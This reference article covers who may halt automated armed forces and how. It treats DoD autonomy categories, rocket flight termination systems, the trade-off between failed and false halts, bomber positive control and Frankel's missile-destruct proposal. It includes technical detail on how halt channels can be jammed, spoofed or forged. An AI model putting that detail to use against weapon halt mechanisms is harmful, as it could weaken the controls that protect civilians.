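# Emergency halt and stand-down authority over automated armed forces

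## What it means to stop an automated force

Emergency halt authority is the recognised right to stop armed forces whose weapons can attack without a person approving each attack. The subject also covers the equipment that carries the order and how weapons behave if the order never reaches them. Armies have always needed ways to call off an attack, and many of these relied on a soldier's ability to hear a shouted order, see a white flag or decide not to shoot. A weapon that picks its own targets has these abilities only if its designers included them.

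An automated force here means military units whose weapons or command software can carry out attacks without a person approving each one. A halt order is any command that stops all or part of such a force, whether it aborts one attack or disables a fleet. Stop authority is the recognised right to issue a halt order, and launch authority is the recognised right to start an attack or activate a force.

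### Which forces count as automated

The US military sorts its weapons by what the human operator does, whatever the sophistication of the machine. Its policy directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines three categories:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A missile that steers itself to a tank the gunner chose is semi-autonomous.
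- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but its design lets operators "intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- An autonomous weapon, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Operator-supervised weapons are formally a subset of this category.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, matches these to the popular phrases "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human out of the loop". The operator is always a person. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the current directive drops the word "human" before "operator", but the directive's glossary still defines an operator as a person.

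An operator stops each category of weapon in a different way. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon can prevent further attacks by selecting no more targets. The supervisor of an operator-supervised weapon has to notice that something is wrong and intervene. The definition of an autonomous weapon does not require any way to intervene after activation, although the directive separately calls for controls that let operators deactivate a system's functions. A force that uses operator-supervised or autonomous weapons therefore counts as automated, while one that uses only semi-autonomous weapons ordinarily does not.

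The boundary between targets selected by a person and targets selected by a weapon is blurry, though. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person or the swarm selected those targets.

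A change in policy can turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an automated one without any change to the hardware. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can reportedly run a whole mission by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. If an army dropped that step, the drones would become automated weapons.

Some weapons can already find and attack targets on their own. Israel's Harpy drone could do this against enemy radars in the early 1990s, and Russia's V2U, in use since February 2025, can reportedly choose and attack targets without a radio link. US policy does not prohibit such weapons, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and senior Pentagon officials have not publicly confirmed whether the Pentagon is developing any. As of mid-2026, Just Security knew of no reports that US forces had deployed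 fully autonomous weapons for offence.

The United States is setting up the organisations that would use unmanned weapons in large numbers. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, with "service-like authorities" (quoted in Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), one of the top-level headquarters that direct US forces in operations. Each service will add its own component command (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

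A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander of the new Autonomous Warfare Command and 1 October 2027 for initial operations (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Vincent, who obtained the memo, notes that a new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns who may halt the resulting units.

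Many of the command's drones will presumably have human pilots, so those units will not be automated forces in the sense used here. But the Pentagon, now also called the War Department, has an AI strategy whose projects include AI-powered swarms and "battle management agents". The definition includes command software because of these agents. If a program picks the targets and assigns the weapons, the force can attack without a person approving each attack, even if all its missiles are ordinary.

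### Six kinds of halt

An order to stop an automated weapon can mean several things, which differ most in what it takes to restart the weapon. The examples in the table are invented.

| Halt | Example | What it takes to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Abort an attack | An operator calls off a drone's dive at a truck because a child has walked up to it | Nothing: the drone can attack something else |
| Hold fire | A ship's automatic gun keeps tracking but does not shoot while a friendly helicopter lands | The crew lifts the order |
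| Recall | Armed drones on patrol turn round and fly back to base | A new mission |
| Stand down | A battery of robotic guns goes out of action at the start of a truce | Somebody with the right to do so reactivates it |
| Disable | A command erases the firing software of a drone that the enemy has captured | Repair, if the owner ever gets the drone back |
| Destroy | A safety officer blows up a missile that has veered towards a town | Nothing can bring it back |

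A mistaken abort loses one attack, while a mistaken order to destroy a weapon loses the weapon and drops wreckage on whatever is below. The mildest effective halt is therefore preferable, but mild halts are sometimes not enough. Holding fire leaves loaded guns in place, and a drone cannot be recalled if it lacks the fuel to get home.

Every halt order involves two further choices. The first is its scope, which can be a single weapon, a unit or the whole force. The second is who holds restart authority, the recognised right to reactivate a force after a halt, which need not belong to whoever stopped it.

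### One halt order, from commander to weapon

Any halt needs a person with stop authority, a halt channel (the radio link, network or physical control through which the order reaches the weapon), a device on the weapon that carries out the order, and a default behaviour (what the weapon does when it receives no orders).

Suppose twelve armed drones are searching a road for enemy vehicles, and an officer learns that refugees have just turned onto it. She wants the drones to break off and return, but first she must establish whether she may order that. If they belong to a neighbouring brigade, she has to find someone whose order their operators will accept, which takes time. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais 2019), a study of how nuclear-armed states would order a launch, separates authority, which is legal or political, from ability, which is physical. The distinction also applies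 to stopping a force. The sergeant at the control station is able to send the order but may not have the authority to, while the defence minister has the authority but no control station from which to send it.

Suppose the officer does have the authority. The control station encodes her order and sends it through a relay aircraft, because hills block the direct path. Ten drones receive it, and nine of them check that the message is genuine, abandon their targets, cut the power to their warheads and turn back. The tenth is already in the last second of its dive and hits its target.

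The other two drones are behind a ridge and receive nothing, so their default behaviour determines what happens next. If they are set to turn back after two minutes without a signal, they keep hunting along the road for up to two more minutes. If they are set to continue the mission, they hunt until they run out of fuel. A default can also just bar a weapon from picking new targets. An earlier version of the Department of Defense directive required this of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft that lost communications, but the 2023 version omits the clause.

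The officer sees that nine drones have acknowledged the halt order and three have not. She cannot tell from her screen whether each of those three has exploded or is still searching for a target.

### Failed halts and false halts

The two drones behind the ridge are an example of a failed halt, in which a force keeps fighting when it should have stopped. The opposite error is a false halt, in which a force stops without a valid order or when stopping was not warranted. If the report of refugees had been wrong and the vehicles had been an armoured column on its way to attack, the nine drones that stopped would have been an example of a false halt. A forged order or a broken receiver can cause a false halt, but so can an honest officer with bad information.

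Much the same faults can cause either one. The Department of Defense directive lists human error, software mistakes, degraded communications, jamming (blocking a signal with noise) and spoofing (sending a false signal that the receiver takes as real) among the causes of weapon failure. It also states that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not "never engaging targets". A force that never fires would have no failed halts, but it would not be worth funding.

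Reducing missed halts tends to increase spurious ones, and vice versa. Suppose a radio channel fails to deliver a genuine halt order 5% of the time and produces a spurious one on 1% of missions. If the designer adds a second, independent channel with the same error rates, they have to choose whether the weapon stops when either channel tells it to or only when both do.

| Design | Failed halt, per genuine order | False halt, per mission |
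|---|---|---|
| One channel | 5% | 1% |
| Two channels, either one stops the weapon | 0.25% | about 2% |
| Two channels, only both together stop it | 9.75% | 0.01% |

If the weapon accepts a stop order from either channel, a genuine order fails only when both channels fail (0.05 × 0.05), but there are two sources of spurious orders. If the weapon needs the order on both channels, a spurious order takes effect only if it appears on both at once (0.01 × 0.01), but a genuine one fails whenever either channel does. People and procedures involve the same trade-off. Letting more officers order a stop makes it more likely that one of them is awake and in contact, but also that one of them is mistaken or disloyal. A stricter check on each message keeps out forgeries but also rejects some genuine orders that arrive garbled.

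Better radios and better information can reduce both errors, but with any given equipment, a rule that reduces one error tends to increase the other. The example's assumption that the two channels fail independently is also optimistic, since a single jammer may well block both.

Whether a failed halt or a false halt is worse depends on what the force is doing. A failed halt is worse when drones are hunting for targets along a road with refugees on it, because the drones could kill the refugees. But if a ship's gun is defending against incoming missiles, a false halt of ten seconds may lose the ship.

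### Always and never

Nuclear planners were the first to face this problem, which for them concerned launching weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense chapter on keeping nuclear weapons safe and under control, states that a US weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it and never in any other circumstances. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never dilemma".

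Both the "never" and "always" requirements are expressed as probabilities. For "never," the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. For "always," the Nautilus Institute's *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) describes how US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, treats the probability that crews receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit the weapon as something that can be tested.

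Lewis and Tertrais explain that the two halves of the always/never dilemma conflict because a state that wants to be certain every lawful launch order will go through may have to accept a greater risk of unauthorised use. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage in which Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear accidents, says more bluntly that political leaders have asked the commands "to do the impossible".

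Weapon designers ease the conflict by deciding in advance how a broken weapon will fail. The Department of Defense describes two kinds of warhead component that do this. A stronglink blocks electrical energy until it receives one particular pattern of pulses, and any other pattern locks it shut. A weaklink is a part the warhead needs in order to detonate, and designers build it to fail in a fire or crash before the stronglink does, so that the warhead can no longer detonate by the time the stronglink fails.

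A fail-safe system does not attack after a fault or loss of contact, while a fail-deadly system does. The standard example of a fail-deadly system is the "dead hand", which would launch nuclear missiles even if the country's leaders were dead. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the Soviet Union considered one but never put it into service; the Russian system Perimetr, which people often confuse with it, needs someone to switch it on, and a person still takes part in the decision to launch.

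Applied to halting, the requirement is that a force must always stop on a valid order and never stop otherwise. A nuclear weapon stays inert until it receives signals, but an automated force that has been activated keeps fighting when signals stop, unless its designers have arranged otherwise. A drone that goes on choosing targets after losing its link is therefore fail-deadly, however small its warhead. "Safe" means only that no attack follows a failure. If a ship's gun fails safe during a missile attack, the crew is still in danger.

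### Without soldiers in the chain

Even a nuclear launch order passes through many people, and the chance that some of them might balk is a weak check that nobody had to design. Lewis and Tertrais cite reports that captains of US missile submarines are expected to make contact if a launch order seems out of place, and at least one captain has indicated that he would insist on confirmation and a justification. They give this little weight because they expect military discipline to make crews follow the order in the vast majority of cases.

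Unlike human soldiers, an automated unit cannot refuse an unlawful order, hesitate over an odd target, or infer from quiet guns and crowds in the street that the war is over. A drone will stop for one of these reasons only if a person notices the reason and sends the order, or if an engineer foresaw it and programmed the drone to respond.

An automated force can stop far more completely than a human army. In a human army, an order to cease fire passes down level by level, and at each level someone has to receive it, believe it and pass it on. If a whole force runs on shared software, one order could in principle stop every unit at once, without depending on anyone down the chain to accept it.

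Soldiers mistakenly ordered to stand down while under attack would probably question the order, but a drone obeys any halt order that is correctly coded. A single false halt of the widest scope could take a country's entire automated force out of action in the middle of a battle. Limiting each order to one unit removes that danger, but a commander who needs to stop everything must then send hundreds of orders, any of which can fail to arrive.

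## Flight termination systems in rocket and missile testing

A flight termination system is separate equipment that ends the flight of a rocket, missile or drone that endangers people. It is the most developed halt mechanism in use, because rockets under test often go wrong and people who live near a test range never agreed to the risk. The US test ranges share a design standard of more than 400 pages, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates commercial launches, and its current safety rules begin with *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

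### How a safety officer stops a stray rocket

Long before launch, analysts draw limit lines that a rocket must not cross. Many of these lines apply to the impact point, the spot where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. The FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) also lists limits on altitude, compass direction and the angle of the flight path. The analysts have to allow for lost tracking data, delays and the chance that the termination system fails. They also have to avoid lines that would make destroying the rocket more dangerous to the public than letting it fly on. For example, destroying a rocket just short of an island may drop debris on the island, when a few more seconds of flight would have carried everything past.

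Suppose a rocket launched from Florida starts to drift back towards the coast.

1. Radar and satellite navigation supply its position and speed, and a computer moves the impact point across a map on the range safety officer's screen.
2. The impact point reaches a limit line. The officer, whose job is to protect the public, sends an "arm" command and then a "destruct" command.
3. Ground computers pass the commands to a transmitter site. When the ranges surveyed their equipment for the Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002), Cape Canaveral's sites stretched from Newfoundland to Antigua. Each site decoded its own outgoing signal and reported back, so the officer knew whether the right command had gone out.
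4. Antennas on the rocket feed two receivers. In the older design, which uses audio tones, tones A and C together mean "arm". The receiver accepts "terminate" only if tone B then takes the place of tone C.
5. The receivers send a firing signal through a safe-and-arm device. On the ground this device keeps a mechanical barrier, or a break in the circuit, between the signal and the explosive. The crew normally arms it before arming the engine ignition, so that no rocket leaves with its destruct charges still locked.
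6. The charges cut open the fuel tanks or split the motor casing, the thrust ends, and the debris falls short of the coast.

A flight termination system does not have to use explosives. With a liquid-fuelled rocket, the officer must be able to shut down the engines first, and on some ranges a shutdown or a parachute is enough. A drone's system can force the control surfaces into a position that prevents gliding. Whatever the method, the standard requires that termination be irrevocable and not detonate the propellant.

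According to the 2025 standard, most ranges allow at most a quarter of a second between the command and the termination, but the officer's reaction time, the displays and the ground network add further delay. Cape Canaveral reported for the 2002 study that a command took 262 milliseconds from the button to the receiver's response with ordinary codes, 1,060 with secret codes and 2,033 with the secret codes used for crewed flights. A rocket moving at 3 kilometres per second covers about 0.8, 3.2 and 6.1 kilometres in those times, so the limit lines have to be set back from the coast by at least that much.

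### Independence from the rocket and from its owner

A rocket often strays because its guidance has failed. If the destruct command had to pass through the guidance computer, the fault that made the command necessary could also block it. The standard therefore requires a termination system that works whatever else on the vehicle has broken. It has its own batteries, and its two halves share no cables or connectors. Engineers mount the duplicate parts as far apart as they can, ideally on opposite sides of the rocket, so that a single fire or piece of shrapnel does not destroy both.

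The system also has a single purpose. The standard calls for keeping the number of parts to "an absolute minimum" and running the terminate signal straight from the receiver to the arming device. The system's software must not contain undocumented features, and independent reviewers must recheck it after every change.

The rules are looser for drones. A remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot may carry only one independent termination path and use its ordinary control link as the second. The independent path takes priority, and the control link must not be able to override or disable it.

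Range safety is also organisationally separate from the missile's owner. On a government range, the owner is a customer, which the standard calls the "range user". Range safety staff control the termination consoles and any keys and interlocks, and the customer may not trigger the system without their approval. The staff enforce the safety policy of the range commander, who has the final say on safety and cannot hand that responsibility to the customer. The likely reason is that a programme manager who has spent years on a missile will be tempted to give it a few more seconds to recover, while the safety officer has nothing to gain from waiting.

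Commercial launches separate safety authority from mission authority less strictly than military ranges do. The eCFR requires each launch operator to appoint a safety official who can examine every part of the operation and has direct access to the mission director. But both work for the operator, and the director gives the final approval to proceed. This is tolerable because the director has little discretion once the rocket is in the air. If valid data show that the rocket has crossed a limit, the system "must abort flight", so rules fixed in advance partly replace the separate chain of command used on a military range.

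### How reliable the system has to be

The first five rows of the table come from the 2025 standard. The last comes from an older FAA rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 417.303 Command control system requirements* (2008), which covered ground equipment.

| Subject | Requirement | Error it mainly prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | At least 99.9%, with 95% confidence | Failed halt |
| Radio signal | 12 decibels (about 16 times) more power than the receiver needs, over 95% of the sphere around the vehicle | Failed halt |
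| Broken parts | No single failure may stop the system from working | Failed halt |
| Order of commands | The receiver obeys "terminate" only after "arm" | False halt |
| Interference | The receiver rejects any signal with less than 80% of the genuine signal's power | Both |
| Unwanted commands from the ground | Probability below 1 in 10 million during a flight | False halt |

The 99.9% reliability figure is a prediction. Demonstrating it with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 3,000 complete trials in a row without a failure, which is impractical when each trial destroys a rocket. The Range Commanders Council instead accepts the requirement as met if the designer follows its rules, tests the components under harsher conditions than they will meet in flight, and checks the whole system before launch.

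The best-known failure to halt a missile in the early years of testing involved the Snark, a winged intercontinental missile with a jet engine. In December 1956, a Snark launched from Cape Canaveral was supposed to return, but it veered off course and did not respond to the destruct command. Trackers last saw it heading towards Brazil, where a farmer reportedly found the wreckage in 1982.

The reliability the FAA requires of a flight termination system depends on the number of casualties expected if a particular failure happens. Above 0.01 expected casualties, the operator needs a highly reliable system. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less reliable system is enough, and the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025), a draft guide to such systems, sets the requirement at 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Below 0.001, the operator may not need a system. Larson, Ricketson and Wilde (2021) explained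 this recent relaxation to launch companies in *Workshop on Advisory Circular (AC) §450.108-1 Flight Abort Rule Development*.

The draft also defines reliability to cover both errors. A system must end the flight when required and must not end the flight of a healthy vehicle. The military standard treats the two errors more unequally. A failure to terminate could kill a bystander, whereas a needless termination usually destroys the customer's rocket. The standard never allows a single fault to block a termination, but it allows one that could cause a needless termination if the fault endangers nobody and the customer formally accepts the risk to the mission.

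### When the signal stops

Many termination systems include what the standard calls a fail-safe, which automatically destroys the vehicle if the command signal disappears for longer than a set time or the battery voltage drops too low. The time limit for a lost signal depends on how quickly the vehicle could reach someone. The limit for low voltage is far shorter, 10 to 20 milliseconds in the newer receivers, because the system has to fire while it still has enough power.

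The standard allows a rocket's two receivers to respond differently to a termination command and to a loss of signal. If an officer commands a termination, either receiver can carry it out alone. If the signal is lost, the designer may wire the receivers so that neither terminates the flight until both have detected a fault, which prevents one broken antenna from destroying a healthy rocket. This division seems sensible because an explicit command is much better evidence of danger than a lost signal.

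The FAA's rules also require an abort if the tracking data become invalid and the rocket could go on to cross a limit. A rule of this kind ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron on 25 May 2017. About four minutes after lift-off from New Zealand, at an altitude of 224 kilometres, a contractor's ground equipment lost contact with the rocket. Safety officials ended the flight, as required by procedures that treat an untracked rocket as dangerous. The rocket was working properly and on course, and Rocket Lab's own receivers had good data throughout. The company's investigation traced the fault to a wrong setting in the contractor's equipment.

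### Commands from the wrong transmitter

Termination receivers traditionally used frequency modulation (FM). An FM receiver locks on to the strongest signal it receives, an effect called capture. The ranges broadcast with kilowatts of power so that a stray signal would have to be even stronger to capture the receiver. This protection lasts only while the range's own transmitter is on the air, so the 2008 rule required any switch between transmitters to be too quick for an unauthorized one to capture the receiver.

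The US Air Force had already lost an aircraft in a similar way. On 29 March 1999, a $45 million Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone, crashed after receiving a termination signal during a flight from Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to the aviation magazine Flight International, which reported on the Air Force's investigation, the signal came from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where technicians were testing a transmitter for Global Hawk flights planned for the following month. Ranges had to coordinate frequencies only with others in the same training area, and Edwards and Nellis were in different areas. But the drone flew high enough to pick up signals from both.

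The manufacturer's early explanation, which Norris reported in the same magazine in 1999, was slightly different. It said the signal was meant for another remotely operated vehicle more than 250 kilometres away, and arrived just as a banking turn made the Global Hawk lose the carrier signal that kept its termination system from activating. The investigators found that no termination transmitter at Edwards was operating during the flight. If so, the signal from Nellis had no stronger signal to overcome. On either account, the receiver worked as its designers intended, and it had no way to identify who sent the command.

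A year after the Global Hawk crash, the Range Commanders Council began studying a more robust command link. The National Security Agency, the US government's authority on codes, advised the ranges to replace their existing systems with a single cryptographic one. It said the older systems depended too much on operating procedures, which it considered too cumbersome for practical use. The study proposed an encrypted digital message that identifies the range, the transmitter and the individual vehicle along with the command. The message also includes a counter, presumably so that a receiver can reject a recording of an earlier message. This format would probably have prevented the crash, because a test signal meant for a different airframe would have carried the wrong vehicle number.

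The 2025 standard covers the digital receivers that came out of this work. It still allows simple tone receivers but has dropped its sections on the older secure type, which relied on secret tone sequences. The stronger protection adds little delay on board, since a digital receiver must act within a millisecond of receiving a complete message. Encryption addressed accidents as much as attacks, though deliberately forged commands are harder to guard against than interference from a neighbour's test.

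### Termination without a human command

An autonomous flight termination system makes the whole decision on board, without confirmation from an officer. Engineers load the limit lines into a computer on the rocket before launch. During the flight, the computer compares them with the rocket's position and speed, and fires the charges if the rocket crosses a line, behaves erratically or starts to break up.

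Autonomous systems appealed to the ranges largely for practical reasons. A command system needs powerful transmitters along the whole flight path and crews to run them. Cape Canaveral also had to use distant stations on some launches because a rocket's exhaust plume weakens radio signals from behind. An onboard computer needs none of this, and it reacts faster because it doesn't have to wait for a person to study a screen or for a signal to cross the ground network. The first launch from Florida to rely on an autonomous system was a SpaceX Falcon 9 in February 2017, and new rockets now usually use one.

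The military standard still allows an autonomous system to replace the command system only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The autonomous system needs at least two independent sources of tracking data, with no gaps longer than three seconds. Shared software is a particular concern because two identical computers running the same faulty program will make the same mistake at the same moment, so the second computer gives no protection. The standard suggests a separate circuit that fires the charges if the processors stop working normally.

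A person still decides what counts as a reason to stop the flight, but does so weeks before launch. This works because the computer only has to determine where the rocket is and where it is going, and instruments measure both well.

A weapon may not stop promptly even after it receives and carries out a halt order. The first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, showed how this can happen. The rocket lost several engines and began to tumble over the Gulf of Mexico. Its autonomous termination system fired charges that blew holes in the tanks, but SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, estimated that the vehicle held together for roughly 40 seconds more. The software and electronics had worked, but the charges were too weak for an unusually sturdy rocket. Nobody was hurt, and SpaceX reworked the system before the next flight.

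### What carries over to combat

The feature of flight termination systems most worth copying in automated weapons is their independence from the vehicle's other systems. The need to stop an automated weapon will be most urgent when its targeting software has gone wrong, and a halt order that depends on the same software may then have no effect. A separate receiver with its own battery, wired directly to whatever disarms the warhead or cuts the motor, would still work. It would add weight and cost, which matters for drones that an army buys by the thousand. The range standard's compromise for remotely piloted aircraft, one independent path backed up by the ordinary control link, looks like a realistic model.

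Another reason to keep the receiver single-purpose is that technicians can then test it from end to end before each flight. If the halt function is part of battle management software, every update to that software could break it, and someone would have to retest it each time.

Rules set beforehand work only partly for drones. A drone can compare its position with a boundary on a map, as a rocket does, and disarm itself if it strays. But such a rule cannot stop a drone from attacking the wrong people inside the boundary. The officer in the earlier example wanted to stop her drones because refugees had turned onto the road. The drones were inside their area, on course and working properly, so no limit line would have stopped them.

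Other parts of the arrangement depend on conditions that a battlefield lacks. Range operators clear people from the area where debris may fall, but a drone brought down over a town would fall on it, perhaps with a live warhead. Range transmitters are strong, close and free from deliberate interference. An enemy would jam them, and if drones were set to self-destruct when they lost the signal, a single jammer could bring down every drone within its reach. Scale is also a problem, since Cape Canaveral's stated requirement in the 2002 study was to handle at most four targets at once.

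Test ranges differ from combat most in who is harmed by a false halt. A range can destroy a rocket whenever it is in doubt, because the rocket was not protecting anyone and the loss falls on a customer who accepted that risk in advance. In combat a false halt can lead to deaths, as with the ship's gun under missile attack. An army would therefore be wrong to terminate as readily as a test range does with most of its weapons. The United States itself changes its approach when a missile passes from testing into service. Its nuclear missiles on alert carry no destruct system that a commander could trigger after launch.

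## Recalling or aborting weapons already launched

A nuclear bomber can turn back after take-off, but a nuclear missile cannot. A ballistic missile has no way to return and land. The US Air Force also chose not to fit destruct devices to its deployed missiles, because it feared that an enemy would learn to trigger them.

### Bombers under positive control

Positive control is a way to launch bombers without committing them to an attack. On warning of an enemy strike, the bombers take off before missiles can destroy them on the ground, fly to a rendezvous point and circle there. They go on to their targets only if they receive a valid order to proceed. If no order comes, they fly home. The procedure is fail-safe, and nobody has to send a recall. However, an enemy can prevent the retaliation by blocking the order to proceed.

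Positive control no longer helps once the order to proceed has gone out. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND Corporation in the early 1960s, told The Real News Network that no authenticated order then existed to stop the bombers after that point, although they needed hours to reach the Soviet Union. The usual explanation was that the Soviets might learn the stop code and use it themselves. Another reason, Air Force officers told Ellsberg, was that the president might lose his nerve or accept a Soviet surrender while the bombers were on their way. This is one man's recollection decades later, but if it is right, the Air Force left out the stop order partly to keep the president from using it.

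Ellsberg also had reason to doubt that every crew would turn back if it received no order to proceed. The commander of a small US base at Kunsan, South Korea, had ten single-seat planes, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. He told Ellsberg that he would send the planes up if he thought they were in danger, although his orders forbade it. They could be out of radio contact within minutes. He thought that without an order to proceed they would come back, or "most of them" would. A pilot who hears nothing may conclude that the base has been destroyed and continue to the target. An uncrewed aircraft programmed to turn back would not depend on a pilot's judgment, so in this respect positive control suits automated weapons better than it suited human crews.

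### Why deployed missiles have no recall

A ballistic missile fires its engines for about five minutes and then coasts. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) gives the total flight time from the United States to Russia as about thirty minutes for a land-based missile and fifteen for one launched from a submarine. After the engines stop, the only ways to prevent the attack are to destroy the warhead or disarm it.

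John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general, and Peter Levin, who runs a technology company, trace the lack of any recall or self-destruct device to Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles during the Cold War. General Thomas Power, one of its early commanders, objected that such a device would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. The command also refused to fit operational missiles with the destruct charges used on its test missiles, because it feared the Soviets might find a way to set them all off in flight.

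American safeguards against a mistaken missile launch operate before the launch, because it cannot be inhibited after lift-off. The Air Force requires software in nuclear systems to make it far easier to inhibit a launch than to enable one, according to the Arms Control Association.

### Frankel's proposal

The most detailed public plan for destroying nuclear missiles after an unauthorised launch came from Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, pointed out that the 1971 Accidents Agreement already obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to "make every effort" to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon involved in an accidental or unauthorised launch.

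Frankel's system would first have to detect the launch. For ballistic missiles, either sensors near the silos or the satellites that watch for enemy launches could do this. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for the satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch after a delay, which would hide where it came from.

Next, somebody has to decide whether the launch was authorised. Frankel gave this decision to the people who hold launch authority, since only they can say which launches they meant to order. If they delegate launch authority in a crisis, they must also delegate the right to destroy launched weapons to the same level. At levels without launch authority, different people would handle launching and destroying.

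The control centre would then send a destruct code through satellites. Frankel calculated the power this needs for 50 different codes of 32 bits, each sent six times. He allowed ten minutes but kept the transmitter silent for nine-tenths of that time, which leaves 60 seconds of sending:

50 × 32 × 6 ÷ 60 = 160 bits per second

Such a slow signal fits into a narrow band of frequencies, where a receiver picks up little noise. A 12-watt transmitter in an orbit 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre would be enough, even with a generous allowance for losses. The calculation covers noise in the receiver but not jamming. The country under attack would want the signal to get through, but a rogue crew might want to block it.

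Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest way to stop it. But the target country would still see a missile coming and might retaliate before it landed, so Frankel wanted a method of destruction that the other side could observe. Charges like those on test missiles could break up the rocket during its ascent, but deciding to use them might well take longer than the ascent. Later, in space, a conventional explosion could destroy the warhead, although a suspicious enemy might think it was staged. Frankel suggested instead setting off the warhead itself at very low yield, far above the Earth, where satellites could detect the X-rays. The launching country would also report the missile's position and path by hotline.

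Under the plan for cruise missiles, a coded message would disarm the warhead, turn the missile towards an ocean or the North Pole, and make it climb to where others could see it.

### Which accidents it would cover

David Mosher of RAND, in *Choices For U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (2004), distinguished three ways an accidental or unauthorised nuclear attack could begin: a launch by a rogue commander or terrorist, a launch caused by a malfunction or training accident, and an intentional launch based on false information. Frankel's system fits the first two well because the legitimate commanders know at once that they did not order the attack.

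The ability to destroy missiles in flight could also help after a launch on false information. A president who launched on warning of an attack would gain about 20 minutes to find out that the warning was false and destroy the missiles. Frankel thought this would make a threat to launch on warning more believable, and therefore a better deterrent. It might also make a president readier to launch. Frankel, citing 40 years of nuclear history, considered it unrealistic that leaders would "play chicken" with missiles they could destroy after launch. But leaders did not have that option during those years, so the record is weak evidence of how they would behave if they did.

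### Could an enemy steal the codes?

The main objection to the system, which Strategic Air Command had raised, is that an enemy with the destruct codes could disarm a retaliatory strike. Frankel answered it in several ways.

- **Guessing.** A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the receiver accepts 100 tries and then closes, the chance of a lucky guess is about 1 in 43 million.
- **Interception.** Each code is a random number agreed in advance. Someone who overhears one learns nothing about the others, and technicians would encrypt new codes before sending them between the missile and the control centre.
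- **Theft.** Separate centres would each hold only some of the codes, or only part of each code, so that a spy in one place could not stop many missiles.
- **Switching the system off.** A second message, the "disable code", would make the missile ignore any later destruct code. Nobody could reverse this remotely.

Frankel proposed the disable code in case a spy steals the destruct codes anyway. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that a president "would want to be told that there is no risk". Commanders who had irrevocably decided on war could use the disable code to make stolen destruct codes useless, even before they sent the launch order. If an enemy stole the disable code instead, the missile would be no harder to stop after launch than missiles are now.

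Frankel concluded that there was no scientific, cryptographic or logical basis for rejecting the destruct system on national security grounds. This seems right for an unauthorised launch, but too strong for a launch on warning. To keep the option of stopping the missiles after a launch on warning, the president must withhold the code that disables the destruct system. As long as the president withholds it, a thief with the destruct codes could stop the missiles too. Better codes make the theft less likely, but the president must still choose between losing the ability to stop the missiles and risking that a thief stops them.

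### Later support and rejection

Frankel had found no official study of the idea, but a committee that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney set up under former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick produced one in 1992. Much of its report is still classified. The non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026) describes a study group that considered destruct devices for ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and even bombs. The group arrived at five options: "passive, active enable, active destruct, bi-national and open source". "Active enable" presumably meant a warhead that stays inert unless it receives a signal after launch, which would be positive control for missiles.

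Almost nothing is public about what the committee recommended on destruct devices or how the Pentagon responded. By contrast, NTI found good evidence that the Pentagon followed the committee's advice to put coded locks on submarine missiles, finishing the work in 1996 or 1997. Retired submarine commanders had told Frankel that they disliked both ideas but somewhat preferred destruct devices, which would not stop a captain from firing. The Navy got the locks, which were much cheaper and gave an enemy no way to destroy a missile in flight.

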